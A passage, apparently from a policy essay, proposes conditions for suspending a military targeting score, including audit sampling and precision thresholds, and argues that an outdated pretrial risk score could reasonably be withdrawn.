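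- the flag rate for any group defined by age, sex or district moves outside a range set beforehand
- nobody has checked a fresh random sample within the past month
- the sample cannot rule out a positive predictive value below the required minimum

The last condition puts the burden of proof on the army. If investigators found 49 fighters among 200 flagged men, the true share of fighters would probably be between 19 and 31 per cent, and the system would stop if the required minimum were above that range. With only five completed investigations, they could not rule out a low share, so the system would also stop.

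Heavy fighting is when displacement, broken phones and new definitions are most likely to have made the scores wrong. Commanders might object to losing the software then, with good reason, because analysts would have to search their intelligence by hand and might miss an attack. A partial suspension would reduce that risk by letting analysts keep using the software to find documents, while nobody could cite a score as a reason to attack. Someone outside the unit that needs the targets should decide when to lift the suspension.

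Suspending a pretrial score would do less harm. Judges made pretrial decisions before the software existed, and the PSA did not improve a judge's accuracy in a randomised trial. A court that discovers its tool is fifteen years old could reasonably stop using it until someone has tested it on recent defendants.
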